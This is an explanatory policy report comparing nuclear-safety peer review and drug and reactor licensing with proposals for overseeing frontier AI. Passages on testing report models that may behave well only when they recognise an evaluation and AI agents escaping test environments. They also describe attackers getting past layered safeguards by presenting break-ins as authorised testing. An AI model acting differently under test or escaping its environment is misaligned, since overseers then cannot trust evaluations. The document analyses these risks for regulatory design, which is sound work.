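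Whether the aid was a mistake depends on what would have happened without it. If the reactors would have run anyway, making them safer was a gain. A British safety expert who recognised the problem told GAO that donors still had to reduce the risks. A group of former NRC officials and experts had reached a similar view in 1993 and advised the agency to strengthen foreign regulators whatever those regulators then decided. The NRC largely followed this advice.

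Western methods of calculating risk also caused a problem, because a plant's owner can make a reactor look safer by choosing favourable failure rates and other assumptions. Jack Ramsey, a former NRC official, worried that some countries wanted the methods to "cook" their accident numbers and justify keeping plants open. At a conference in 1999, Lithuanian officials cited calculated risk figures as evidence that one of their RBMKs had become safer. Several American experts told GAO that the presentation was misleading. The US Energy Department considered risk calculations useful mainly for finding a plant's weak points, and warned against treating the final number as proof of safety unless outsiders had checked the whole analysis.

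Governments could also ask American, French, British and German experts whether a Soviet-designed reactor was safe enough and use the answer they liked best, because no international standard defined "safe enough".

The training had lasting effects on people. NRC staff spent about a decade helping Russian specialists carry out a full risk assessment of a newer reactor at Kalinin, and by 2005 the Russians could do one on their own. According to GAO, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia made the most progress in adopting Western safety practices, and Russia made the least. Advice seems to have worked best where regulators already wanted to be strict but lacked the means.

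### Why the prospect of EU membership worked

Bulgaria and Lithuania had agreed in the 1990s to close reactors in return for grants from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. Bulgaria, whose grant was worth $28 million, promised to close reactors only if it had enough replacement energy, which it never obtained. Lithuania promised to close one reactor by mid-1998 unless its own regulator renewed the licence, which it did.

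In July 1997 the European Commission set out what countries in central and eastern Europe would have to do to join the EU, including meeting Western standards of nuclear safety. It insisted that three countries close eight reactors, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Early Soviet Reactors and EU Accession*, and all eight later closed.

| Reactors | Earlier promise or proposal | Closed |
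|---|---|---|
| Kozloduy 1–4, Bulgaria | All four by 1998, under the 1993 grant | Two at the end of 2002, two at the end of 2006 |
| Ignalina 1–2, Lithuania | Unit 1 by mid-1998, under the 1994 grant | End of 2004 and end of 2009 |
| Bohunice V1, units 1–2, Slovakia | Between 2008 and 2012, proposed by Slovakia | End of 2006 and end of 2008 |

The European Commission rejected Slovakia's first timetable for closing the plant. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the Commission's chief negotiator, François Lamoureux, called the closure the only remaining obstacle to opening membership talks with Slovakia. Bulgaria closed its last two old reactors on December 31, 2006 and joined the EU the next day.

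Membership was worth far more to these countries than any safety grant, and the EU could refuse it. The accession treaties also contained fixed closure dates, without the escape clauses of the earlier deals. That mattered in Lithuania, which joined in 2004 but did not have to close its second reactor until the end of 2009. In a 2008 referendum, most voters wanted to keep it open longer, but turnout was too low for the vote to count, and the government closed the reactor on time.

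The EU also paid towards dismantling the reactors. The European Commission (2011) acknowledged that early closure was an exceptional burden for countries of modest means. Financial aid could sometimes bring about a closure without the offer of EU membership. Ukraine shut the last reactor at Chernobyl in December 2000 after the G7 had held out the prospect of about $2.3 billion in loans and grants.

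WISE, an anti-nuclear campaign group, complained that the accession deals let the reactors run about five years longer on average than earlier agreements had. But Bulgaria and Lithuania had not been keeping those agreements. WISE also pointed out that the EU had no specific nuclear safety standards, so it would struggle to enforce promised upgrades at other reactors once a country had joined.

The method could not work in countries with no prospect of joining. Armenia still runs its old reactor at Metsamor, and Russia was still operating several RBMKs in 2025.

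### A treaty without penalties

Chernobyl also led governments to consider international safety rules. They quickly agreed to notify one another of accidents and to help in emergencies, but took longer to agree on rules for how each country ran its own reactors. At an IAEA conference in 1991, Klaus Töpfer, Germany's minister for nuclear safety, surprised delegates from outside Europe by proposing binding minimum requirements based on existing IAEA standards. He argued that a serious accident in any country set back nuclear power in all of them.

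The United States and Japan opposed binding standards. They feared that an international system would waste effort reviewing well-run programmes instead of concentrating on weak ones. Most other countries with reactors also regarded safety as a national responsibility. Some countries that had no reactors but were close to a neighbour's wanted binding technical rules and an international regulator, because they bore part of the risk and had no say in how the neighbour managed it.

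The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, followed the American position. Its members must have an independent regulator, give priority to safety throughout a plant's life and test their emergency plans. These are general principles, and each country largely decides how to meet them.

Every three years each government writes a report on what it has done to meet its obligations. Other governments can read it and send questions. Officials then meet in Vienna in six groups, each including one of the six countries with the most reactors. Each government presents its report to its group, answers questions about it, and comments on the other reports. These discussions are confidential. A country that breaks its obligations may face uncomfortable questions, but the treaty provides no sanctions.

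The negotiators wanted the countries with the most worrying reactors to join, and a treaty with penalties might have kept them away. By 2010 the convention had 65 member countries, including every country with an operating power reactor. Iran, where Russia was helping to complete the Bushehr plant, had not ratified it.

### Did peer review change anything?

GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2010) surveyed 64 members of the convention, and 32 responded. Most considered the convention useful, especially the duty to have a strong, independent regulator and the work of writing the national report. Half thought the lack of performance measures limited its value. For example, a government could write that it had improved its inspections without giving figures to compare them with inspections three years earlier. Some members also lacked the staff to participate fully, and fewer countries were posting their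 reports on the IAEA's public website than in 2005.

These answers are weak evidence that the convention prevented accidents. The officials who replied were judging a process they took part in, and half of the members did not complete the survey. Countries with Soviet-designed reactors were also getting foreign aid, and some were negotiating to join the EU, so it is hard to attribute their improvements to peer review.

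The IAEA also sends teams of foreign regulators to examine a country's system. In October 2010 regulators from countries including China, Finland and Mexico visited the NRC's offices and two American plants. They praised the agency's training and inspections, but saw signs that American plant owners had been slower than owners in many other countries to upgrade equipment voluntarily. They also suggested that the NRC adopt more of the IAEA's standards. The team could not require the NRC or the plant owners to act on its findings.

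Five months later an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Japan had been a member of the convention from the start, but its nuclear regulator was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. The convention requires the two roles to be separate. An IAEA team that visited in 2007 had judged the regulator effectively independent and suggested only that the law could make this clearer. After the accident, a Japanese parliamentary inquiry concluded that the regulators had served the industry's interests. Japan created a new regulator outside the ministry in 2012.

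This is the strongest evidence against relying on peer review alone. The regulator's independence was the duty members valued most, and the problem in Japan was visible on an organisation chart. Politeness may be part of the explanation, because officials whose own country will also be reviewed have a reason to be gentle with others.

Regulators moved faster after the Fukushima disaster. Several, including those of Belgium, Canada, Russia and the United States, began planning for accidents at more than one reactor on the same site, and many focused on backup generators and other emergency equipment. *Safety Has Improved Since Fukushima, Says US Government Report*, published by the British pro-nuclear group SONE, summarises these changes. The accident prompted them, though international meetings probably helped regulators compare what they had learned.

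In 2013 Switzerland tried to strengthen the treaty itself. It proposed an amendment that would have required new reactors to limit radioactive releases in an accident, and older ones to come as close to that standard as was practical. The United States and Russia were among the opponents, and in 2015 the members adopted the goal as a declaration without legal force. The EU had again made a firmer commitment, putting a similar goal into a binding directive for its members in 2014.

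### Peer pressure for AI

International arrangements for AI are at about the stage nuclear safety had reached in the early 1990s, with many shared concerns but few obligations. The main arrangements are the network of government AI institutes, a declaration that some governments and companies signed in Paris in November 2026, and the UN Secretary-General's proposal for a global framework.

The network, whose members tested Llama 3.1 together in 2024, is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. No treaty obliges its members to disclose anything, and nobody reviews how well a member institute does its job. If an institute stopped sharing its results, the others would have no formal remedy.

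Signatories of the Paris Call promise more. According to the text on the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) page, developers of frontier models commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support tests by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise to have ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training. All signatories agree to publish their evaluation findings, except sensitive ones, in a standard format and to share information on serious incidents.

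A standard format could let readers compare one model's results with another's, fixing one of the weaknesses that members found in the nuclear convention. But the signatories decide which findings are too sensitive to publish, and a dangerous result is more likely to be sensitive than a reassuring one. Developers might also choose tests that make their models look safe, as some owners of Soviet-designed reactors did with risk calculations. Outside evaluators could catch this, but they would be involved only if the developer considered it appropriate.

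The declaration contains no deadlines or penalties. It leaves enforcement to national authorities, which can act only where their own laws give them power. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports criticism from the French safety group CeSIA that the declaration lacks means of enforcement, and notes that it sets no shared limits on risk.

Its membership is also incomplete. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments on the day of signing. The Dutch list from the next day named nine, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The nuclear convention was weak, but at least its meetings brought together the governments of every country with a working power reactor.

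At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with credible, independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Governments have yet to decide who would conduct the reviews or what would happen to a country that refused.

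| | What members disclose | Who reviews it | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | A national report every three years | Other member governments, in private | Questions and criticism |
| Institute network | What each institute chooses to share | Other institutes compare methods and results | No formal consequence |
| Paris Call | Models' abilities, limitations and known risks, plus test findings that are not sensitive | Independent evaluators "where appropriate", and national authorities | No penalty in the declaration, though national law may apply |
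| UN proposal | Undecided, but Guterres wants openness about incidents and near misses | Undecided, but independent | Undecided |

Guterres told the Security Council the next day that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had won public trust "because we acted to hold their makers to account" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). In nuclear safety, national regulators did most of this. International oversight consists largely of reports, visits and questions, and it has worked best when a country had something else to gain by improving.

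An AI framework could offer such a reward. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give countries in the Global South a basic level of computing power. If only countries that accepted outside testing could use the pools, a government without an AI industry would have a good reason to join. The United States and China, where companies develop most of the leading models, already have their own chips, so they would lose little by staying out, just as Russia lost little when the EU made closing old reactors a condition of membership.

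## Whether frontier AI can be approved like a drug or licensed like a reactor

Unlike declarations and peer review, an approval system would take away developers' freedom to release a model that other governments consider dangerous. In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, called for such a system modelled on the FDA (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). Some members of Congress have proposed letting officials block dangerous models. The White House's outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, had ruled out formal licensing that summer, according to *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (PYMNTS, 2026).

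Carpenter and Ezell's account of what makes approval work for drugs comes down to five conditions: an identifiable product, identifiable firms, tests that measure risk, testing and development that officials can observe, and an enforceable ban on unapproved products. In 2024 they doubted that frontier AI met these conditions but thought it might later. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, alongside the statistics and medical research it depends on.

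### What exactly would the regulator approve?

The FDA approves a particular molecule. Every patient takes the same substance, so the agency can learn about it by combining thousands of reports. An AI developer can change a model after approval by training it further, giving it tools such as a web browser, or writing software that helps it carry out long tasks. Any of these changes can make the model more dangerous. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product, and whether an incident with one version is evidence about another.

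When Anthropic put Fable 5 back on the market in July 2026, it had added a filter. If a regulator had treated the updated version as a new product, the review would have delayed a safety improvement. But if developers could change anything without a review, they could get approval for a version with strict safeguards and then loosen them.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI in stages, offers a compromise in which the developer would tell the regulator about a change and repeat a sample of the original tests while the model stayed in use. The FDA already does something similar for medical devices that contain AI, letting a manufacturer describe planned changes in its application and later make them without applying again. This works best when the manufacturer can predict what a change will do, which is easier for software that measures tumours than for a general-purpose model.

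The regulator also has to decide which models need approval. Most proposals set a threshold for the computation used in training. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that this misses capable small models. In 2024 OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers had found that a model could do better by spending more computation on each answer. It is also unclear what counts as training. A developer might not count failed runs or the computation used to generate training data. It could also use a regulated model to discover a more efficient design, then train an equally dangerous successor below the threshold.

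### Who would have to apply?

A drug application has a sponsor, a company that answers for the trials and employs people to deal with the regulator. Frontier AI also has a short list of likely applicants. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American firms in 2025, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on its systems. State laws on safety plans and incident reports are also pushing these firms to hire the kind of staff a regulator would deal with. California, New York and now Illinois have such laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

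Other companies can change a model's risks after its developer releases it. A startup that retrains an open-weight model may not have the money to test it thoroughly and may not know what data the original developer used. Requiring every such company to get approval would overwhelm the regulator, but exempting them all would leave any risks they add unreviewed.

Critics expect approval to protect the largest firms from competition. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay opposing licensing, argues that these firms can pay for lawyers and survive a delay, while startups, universities and open-source developers cannot. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), which favours stronger regulation, also says that the FDA's requirements have hindered competition.

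Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* finds a more complicated pattern in a mathematical model of approval. When testing is short, the regulator is more likely to approve bad products from large firms and reject good ones from small firms, and the pattern reverses when testing is long. Supporters of licensing can point out that a high computing threshold would exempt most startups, and *Certified Safe* suggests subsidies for smaller applicants. But as computation gets cheaper, a fixed threshold would cover more firms each year.

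Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the large developers themselves, for example any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research. The rules could then cover activities that model tests miss, such as protecting research secrets or guarding against sabotage by employees. The industry is also concentrated, and ten companies are easier to supervise than thousands of model versions. A small company that made a breakthrough cheaply would escape these rules, at least at first.

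### What 30,000 clean tests prove

Drug reviewers know many of the dangers to look for. Doctors have studied liver damage from medicines for decades, for example, and can estimate its frequency and severity. AI testers know much less about what to look for, since nobody can estimate the probability of some harms and there may be others that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI "red teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave, with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

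Even when testers know what they are looking for, rare harms take many trials to rule out. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that a harm occurs less than once in 10,000 uses. If it occurred exactly that often, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials would be 0.9999ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *n* is 29,956, so the regulator needs about 30,000 trials without a harmful result. Dividing three by the rate to be ruled out gives approximately the same number. The last column of the table shows what each result would mean for an imaginary model that answers 100 million requests a day.

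| Trials with no harmful result | Highest rate not ruled out | Possible harmful answers per day |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000, as in a large drug trial | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 0.1 |

AI regulation has an advantage over drug regulation because a developer can run 30,000 short tests in an afternoon, while few drug companies could afford a trial of that size. But people also use a popular model far more often than they take any one drug, so a seemingly low rate of harmful answers can still mean thousands of them.

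The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble ordinary use. Attackers deliberately search for prompts that get past a model's safeguards, whereas patients don't search for ways to make a drug harm other people. If one prompt in ten million gets past the safeguards, a test of 30,000 random prompts will almost certainly miss it. An attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly and post it online, and it may work almost every time for people who copy it.

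The trials must also be independent. If testers write 100 requests and reword each one 300 times, but the model responds the same way to every version of a request, the 30,000 prompts give only 100 independent results. That is too few to rule out failures rarer than about 3 in 100.

A model that can recognise a test creates a worse problem, because that recognition may affect every result. Carpenter and Ezell raised the possibility in 2024 that training could teach models to behave well during tests and differently afterwards. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that, in 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation of its behaviour. This does not prove that the model behaved better as a result, but a regulator could no longer assume that it would behave as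 well for customers as it did in the test.

Testers can make their tests look more like real work, watch the model in ordinary use, or study its internal computations for signs that it responds differently to tests. None of these methods yet gives a regulator a number like the ones in the table. Drug reviewers can calculate how many patients a trial needs because being in a trial does not itself change how a patient's liver works.

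### Work that officials can see

A company can't easily test a drug on 3,000 people in secret, because hospitals, doctors and ethics committees all take part, and the company needs their records to get approval. The FDA sees less after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. The companies were already selling the drugs, so they had less reason to hurry.

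AI developers can train and test models entirely on their own computers, and those models can cause harm before anyone buys them. A failed drug usually sits on a shelf, but thieves could copy an unreleased model, the developer's staff could misuse it, and AI agents have already escaped test environments. A regulator that first examines a model just before its release would be too late to prevent any of this.

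*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) therefore proposes that regulation start before training. Companies would first have to tell the government about planned frontier training runs. If the risks grew, they would also have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe, as nuclear operators do for their plants. Eventually they might need permission to begin a run.

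*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes an EU framework that calls for developers to explain in a report why they decided to go ahead with a release. Officials can then check this reasoning, but the developer has already made the decision.

Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is generally wary of new AI rules but considers it practical in principle to require labs to evaluate an internal model before using it to develop its successor. He asks who would set the criteria and decide whether the model had passed. If the developer does both, this is close to what happens now. If officials do, they need access to unreleased models and enough expertise to disagree with the developers.

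Officials could probably detect the largest training runs, which need huge data centres and a lot of electricity. They could also require cloud companies to report them. Smaller runs that modify an existing model would be much harder to find. Close supervision also requires many staff. Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. An AI regulator would have far fewer firms to watch, but it would compete with them for experts.

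### Stopping what the regulator has not approved

The FDA has a lot of help enforcing its decisions, because doctors hesitate to prescribe unapproved medicines, pharmacies don't stock them, and insurers refuse to pay for them. The AI Now Institute notes that AI has no comparably mature second line of defence. Cloud companies, app stores and insurers could fill that role, but people can run open-weight models at home without them.

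Strict rules might also drive developers abroad. Carpenter and Ezell respond that Europe's drug standards were weaker than American ones at first but moved towards them. That is encouraging, but European drug companies wanted to sell in the United States. A foreign group that gives away a model may not care about American customers, so the United States would need other governments' help to enforce a ban.

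In the United States, a ban could also conflict with constitutional protection of free speech. The critics' essay argues that requiring approval for a tool that produces speech sounds like a "prior restraint", in which the government controls speech before anyone hears it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that a general approval system would be constitutional. The outcome may depend largely on what officials test. A rule against releasing models that can break into hospital networks would probably be easier to defend than one that let officials judge the opinions in a model's output.

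### Why a veto makes firms test more

Supporters value approval partly because the threat of refusal makes firms test more. In a mathematical model by Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009), this happens even if the firm and the regulator disagree only about how good the product must be.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. A developer thinks its new model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A safe model passes every test, and a dangerous one passes each test half of the time. Each pass therefore doubles the odds that the model is safe:

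| | Developer decides | Regulator decides |
|---|---|---|
| Required confidence that the model is safe | 80% | 99% |
| Passes needed | 2 | 7 |
| Dangerous models that get through | 25% | 0.8% |

Without a regulator, the developer would stop testing after two passes, when it was 80% confident. The regulator's higher bar makes it continue until the seventh pass, which raises the figure to just above 99%. The developer therefore learns more about its own product, even though the regulator runs no tests itself.

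The higher bar also costs money. If each test costs $5 million and the developer gives up after a failure, it can expect to spend about $22 million, with roughly a 50% chance of approval. It would not start unless approval was worth about $45 million, so some safe products would never reach the market. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) found that when evidence is expensive enough, society does better to let the firm decide. Tests costing tens of millions of dollars would not deter a developer that expected billions in sales, but they could easily stop a university from releasing a model.

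Unreliable tests can also attract applicants whose models break the rules. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) considers a developer that knows its model is one of these. The developer still gains by applying if its chance of wrongly passing, multiplied by the value of the market, exceeds the cost of applying. If the chance is 5% and approval is worth $1 billion, applying is profitable whenever it costs less than $50 million. If the developer can submit ten slightly different versions, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

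A developer that expects to apply again has a reason not to gamble like this. Drug companies earn most from their newest products, so even profitable ones need to stay on good terms with the FDA. Carpenter and Ezell consider this incentive an important part of the system. It should work at least as well on the leading AI developers, which replace their models more often than drug companies replace their drugs. It would do little to restrain a company about to run out of money.

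### What a reactor licence would add

A reactor licence covers a machine at a fixed site for decades. The NRC keeps inspectors at every operating plant, and the owner cannot move the reactor unnoticed, whereas an AI model can be copied and sent over the internet. Engineers also understand reactor physics well enough to calculate how quickly the fuel will heat up if the cooling fails, and they design several barriers in case one breaks. AI developers can predict a model's average performance from the computation and data used to train it, but specific abilities sometimes appear unexpectedly.

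*AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) compared American agencies partly by counting terms in their regulations. The NRC ranked in the 98th percentile for both risk assessment and uncertainty assessment, while the FDA ranked in the 95th percentile for risk and last for uncertainty. This is weak evidence that the NRC is the better model, because FDA reviewers use trial statistics to deal with uncertainty whether or not the regulations contain those terms. The study was meant only to find agencies worth examining, and the Environmental Protection Agency scored highest overall.

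The NRC's method of calculating risk is attractive for AI because it lets regulators estimate how likely a disaster is before one happens. In a hypothetical reactor, a large pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. Either of two pumps can cool the core, and each fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, the core overheats by this route once in 10 million years (1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100).

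Now suppose one pump failure in ten has a cause that disables both pumps, such as a flood or a maintenance mistake repeated on both. The chance that both fail rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 925. The core overheats about once every 925,000 years, nearly eleven times as often, even though each pump is as reliable as before. At Fukushima, the tsunami flooded several backup generators at once.

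AI developers use layers too. A model may refuse a dangerous request, a separate filter may block the answer, and a monitoring system may alert the staff. If each layer misses one attack in 100 and the failures are independent, one attack in a million gets through. But developers may have trained all three on similar data. An attacker who presents a break-in as authorised security testing might then get past all three once in 1,000 attempts. Someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 0.1% chance of getting through at least once in the first case and 63% in the second.

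Unlike a faulty pump, an attacker learns from each attempt. For terrorist attacks, the NRC specifies the kind of attackers a plant must be able to resist and tests the guards with mock assaults, rather than calculating the chance of an attack as it does for a broken pipe. *Certified Safe* proposes something similar for data centres that hold powerful models, with security levels based on the resources of the attackers each centre can keep out.

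Throughout a frontier model's life, inspectors could visit the data centres that hold it, check who has access and order improvements, as they can at a licensed reactor. This would work well for a model that stays on its developer's servers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, or a thief takes them, there is no longer a single site to inspect.

### Gates during training, or approval for each use

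*Certified Safe* would put checks throughout development. It borrows mainly from how the Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft designs and describes a possible new agency inside the Energy Department.

| Phase | What the developer does | What it needs to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Plans the model and estimates the computation | A report to the regulator; above 10²⁶ operations, the other phases apply |
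| Before training | Describes the design, data, security and expected abilities | Authorisation to train |
| Training | Tests saved versions of the model as it improves | An agreed list of requirements, a test plan and the final model |
| Showing compliance | Runs the tests while officials watch some and repeat others | A deployment card setting out where and how people may use the model |
| After deployment | Reports incidents and tests the model again | Continued compliance, or the regulator can suspend approval |

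The developer must predict what the model will be able to do at several points in training. If it improves much faster than predicted, officials can pause the run. Developers have a reason to predict honestly, because underestimating the model risks a pause and overestimating it means paying for security they do not need.

The proposal leaves the hardest part, the list of requirements, for the regulator to write. An aircraft's emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after a crash landing, which an engineer can check with a stopwatch. Nobody has an equally simple test for whether an AI agent will stay within its instructions for a year. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that very specific requirements can miss important dangers and give a false sense of safety.

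It also makes aircraft certification sound more reliable than it is by counting only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. That leaves out the 346 people who died when two Boeing 737 MAX jets, a model the Federal Aviation Administration had certified, crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019.

The AI Now Institute would apply FDA-style checks mainly to applications. A hospital that buys a tool for detecting strokes can compare its results with doctors' diagnoses, and a regulator can check how many strokes the tool misses and whether patients do better. A general-purpose model that applications are built on has too many possible uses to list or test. For those models, the institute recommends documentation, including of the training data, and suggests looking at how financial regulators handle risks to the whole financial system. It takes no position on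 whether AI needs a new agency.

It also proposes that companies prove their products work. A hiring tool might pass every safety test and still pick candidates no better than random selection would. The FDA has weighed benefits against risks since 1962, while most AI proposals focus on harm.

Approving each application of AI would not stop someone from using a general-purpose model directly to plan a cyberattack, because that person would never seek approval. The AI Now Institute's proposal would catch a faulty medical tool, whereas *Certified Safe* is aimed at abilities that are dangerous whatever the developer intended.

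Others would keep the testing but give it to a body outside the government. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under White House control. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said the industry and the administration might agree on something like FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA can expel its members, so a private body can have real power. Without the threat of expulsion, an audit gives a developer much less reason to run the extra five tests.

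### Did the FDA cost lives by waiting?

Critics of AI licensing often begin with drugs that reached Americans late. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* cites propranolol, a heart medicine that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. The paper reports estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. It also argues that officials are too cautious because the public blames them for approving a harmful drug but rarely notices the people who died waiting for a good one.

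The Federalist Society's *The Proper Role of Rules in a Gloriously Unruly Economy* gives the example of Abigail Burroughs, who had run out of conventional cancer treatments at 21. In 2001 she and her family campaigned unsuccessfully for access to Erbitux, then an unapproved drug. She died that June. The FDA approved Erbitux for colon cancer in 2004 and for head and neck cancer, the kind she had, in 2006. Nobody knows whether the drug would have saved her, but she could not wait for better evidence.

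The critics also have statistical evidence. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new drugs introduced each year fell by more than half after the 1962 law. He attributed the fall to regulation and saw little sign that the drugs still being introduced were better. Defenders of the law reply that the decline began before 1962, that other countries also had fewer new drugs, and that some of the drugs that were never introduced may not have worked.

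The delay compared with Europe later disappeared. *Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Aminawung and colleagues, 2012) compared approvals from 2001 to 2010. The FDA's median review took 322 days, against 366 for its European counterpart, and 64% of the drugs approved in both places reached the United States first. Congress had let the FDA charge companies fees from 1992 so that it could hire more reviewers. The earlier delay was therefore partly due to a shortage of reviewers. The AI Now Institute warns, however, that the fees give companies influence over the agency.

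Approving drugs quickly can also harm patients. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its manufacturer withdrew it in 2004. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. A count of lives lost to delay needs to account for the lives saved by caution, which are just as hard to see.

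Testing takes up most of the time needed to develop a drug. The critics' essay cites an estimate of 10 to 15 years from discovery to approval. The FDA's review takes six to ten months, so abolishing the review would shorten the process by only 3% to 8%. Critics can fairly reply that companies run such long trials because the FDA demands them. But doctors would need much of the same evidence anyway, since most drugs that enter trials prove unsafe or ineffective.

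Delay could do more harm with AI because, according to the essay, models often last only 10 to 15 months before a newer one replaces them. A six-month review after training would take up 40% to 60% of that time, while hospitals and software companies kept using an older model. To limit the delay, *Certified Safe* proposes that officials agree on the tests during training and check results as they arrive. Developers already test their models before release, so a review that ran alongside those tests might add only weeks. It would take longer if the regulator had too few experts, as the FDA did before 1992.

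### Who made American reactors so expensive?

American power companies cancelled every reactor they ordered from 1974 to 1978, and then ordered no more for about 30 years. Critics blame regulators for much of this. The NRC kept adding requirements while plants were under construction, especially after a fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975 and the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Owners had to redesign systems and sometimes rip out finished work, while interest accumulated on their debt. At 10% a year, a debt of $1 billion grows to $1.6 billion in five years.

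But companies had begun cancelling reactor orders well before Three Mile Island. Demand for electricity grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, so companies no longer needed all the plants they had planned, and high interest rates made slow projects expensive.

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that more than half of the cost increase from 1976 to 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the rise. Workers' productivity at recent plants was as low as one-thirteenth of what the industry had expected. Regulation may have caused some of the soft costs, because inspections and paperwork need supervisors, so the study does not show that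 the NRC was blameless.

The newest American reactors, at Vogtle, offer evidence both for and against blaming regulation for delays in nuclear construction. The NRC licensed their construction in February 2012, and the second did not enter service until 2024. Most of the delay therefore came after the licence, as the builders struggled with unfinished designs and faulty components, and Westinghouse, the reactors' designer, went bankrupt in 2017. But Westinghouse had also had to strengthen the outer building against aircraft crashes after the NRC certified an earlier version of the design.

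Experience abroad suggests that strict licensing does not have to make reactors unaffordable. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that costs rose much more slowly in many other countries than in the United States, and fell in South Korea, where companies repeatedly built similar reactors with experienced crews. Supporters of a single national regulator also point to the industry's early growth. *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025) credits the commercialisation of nuclear power in the United States partly to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which opened the industry to private companies under a single federal regulator. But that regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission, was also responsible for promoting the industry.

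The American experience with reactors is a stronger argument against changing AI requirements halfway through a project than against having them. *Certified Safe* proposes that the developer and the regulator settle the requirements only during training, so a company could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model before it knew what it had to prove, much as power companies once built whole reactors before they knew whether they could run them. The regulator could publish most of the requirements in advance and add new ones only for dangers it discovered during training, though it would probably discover some every time because the technology changes so quickly.

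## American review of AI models before release

No federal law requires a company to get approval before it releases an AI model. Since June 2026, companies have been able to let the government test a model for up to 30 days before release, and officials have pressed two leading developers to withhold or change a model. A foreign government that wanted to copy this system, or to rely on its results as Zambia relies on European drug assessments, would have little public information beyond a three-page executive order, because the detailed rules are unpublished and the tests are classified.

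### From "an FDA drug" to a voluntary review

By May 2026, CAISI had reportedly carried out 40 evaluations of models before their release. On May 5 the Commerce Department announced new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Some officials wanted to go further, having been alarmed that spring by the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find weaknesses in software.

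The next day Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an executive order under which companies would release future models after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Law, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, reportedly played down the remark inside the administration (Görgen, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, 2026).

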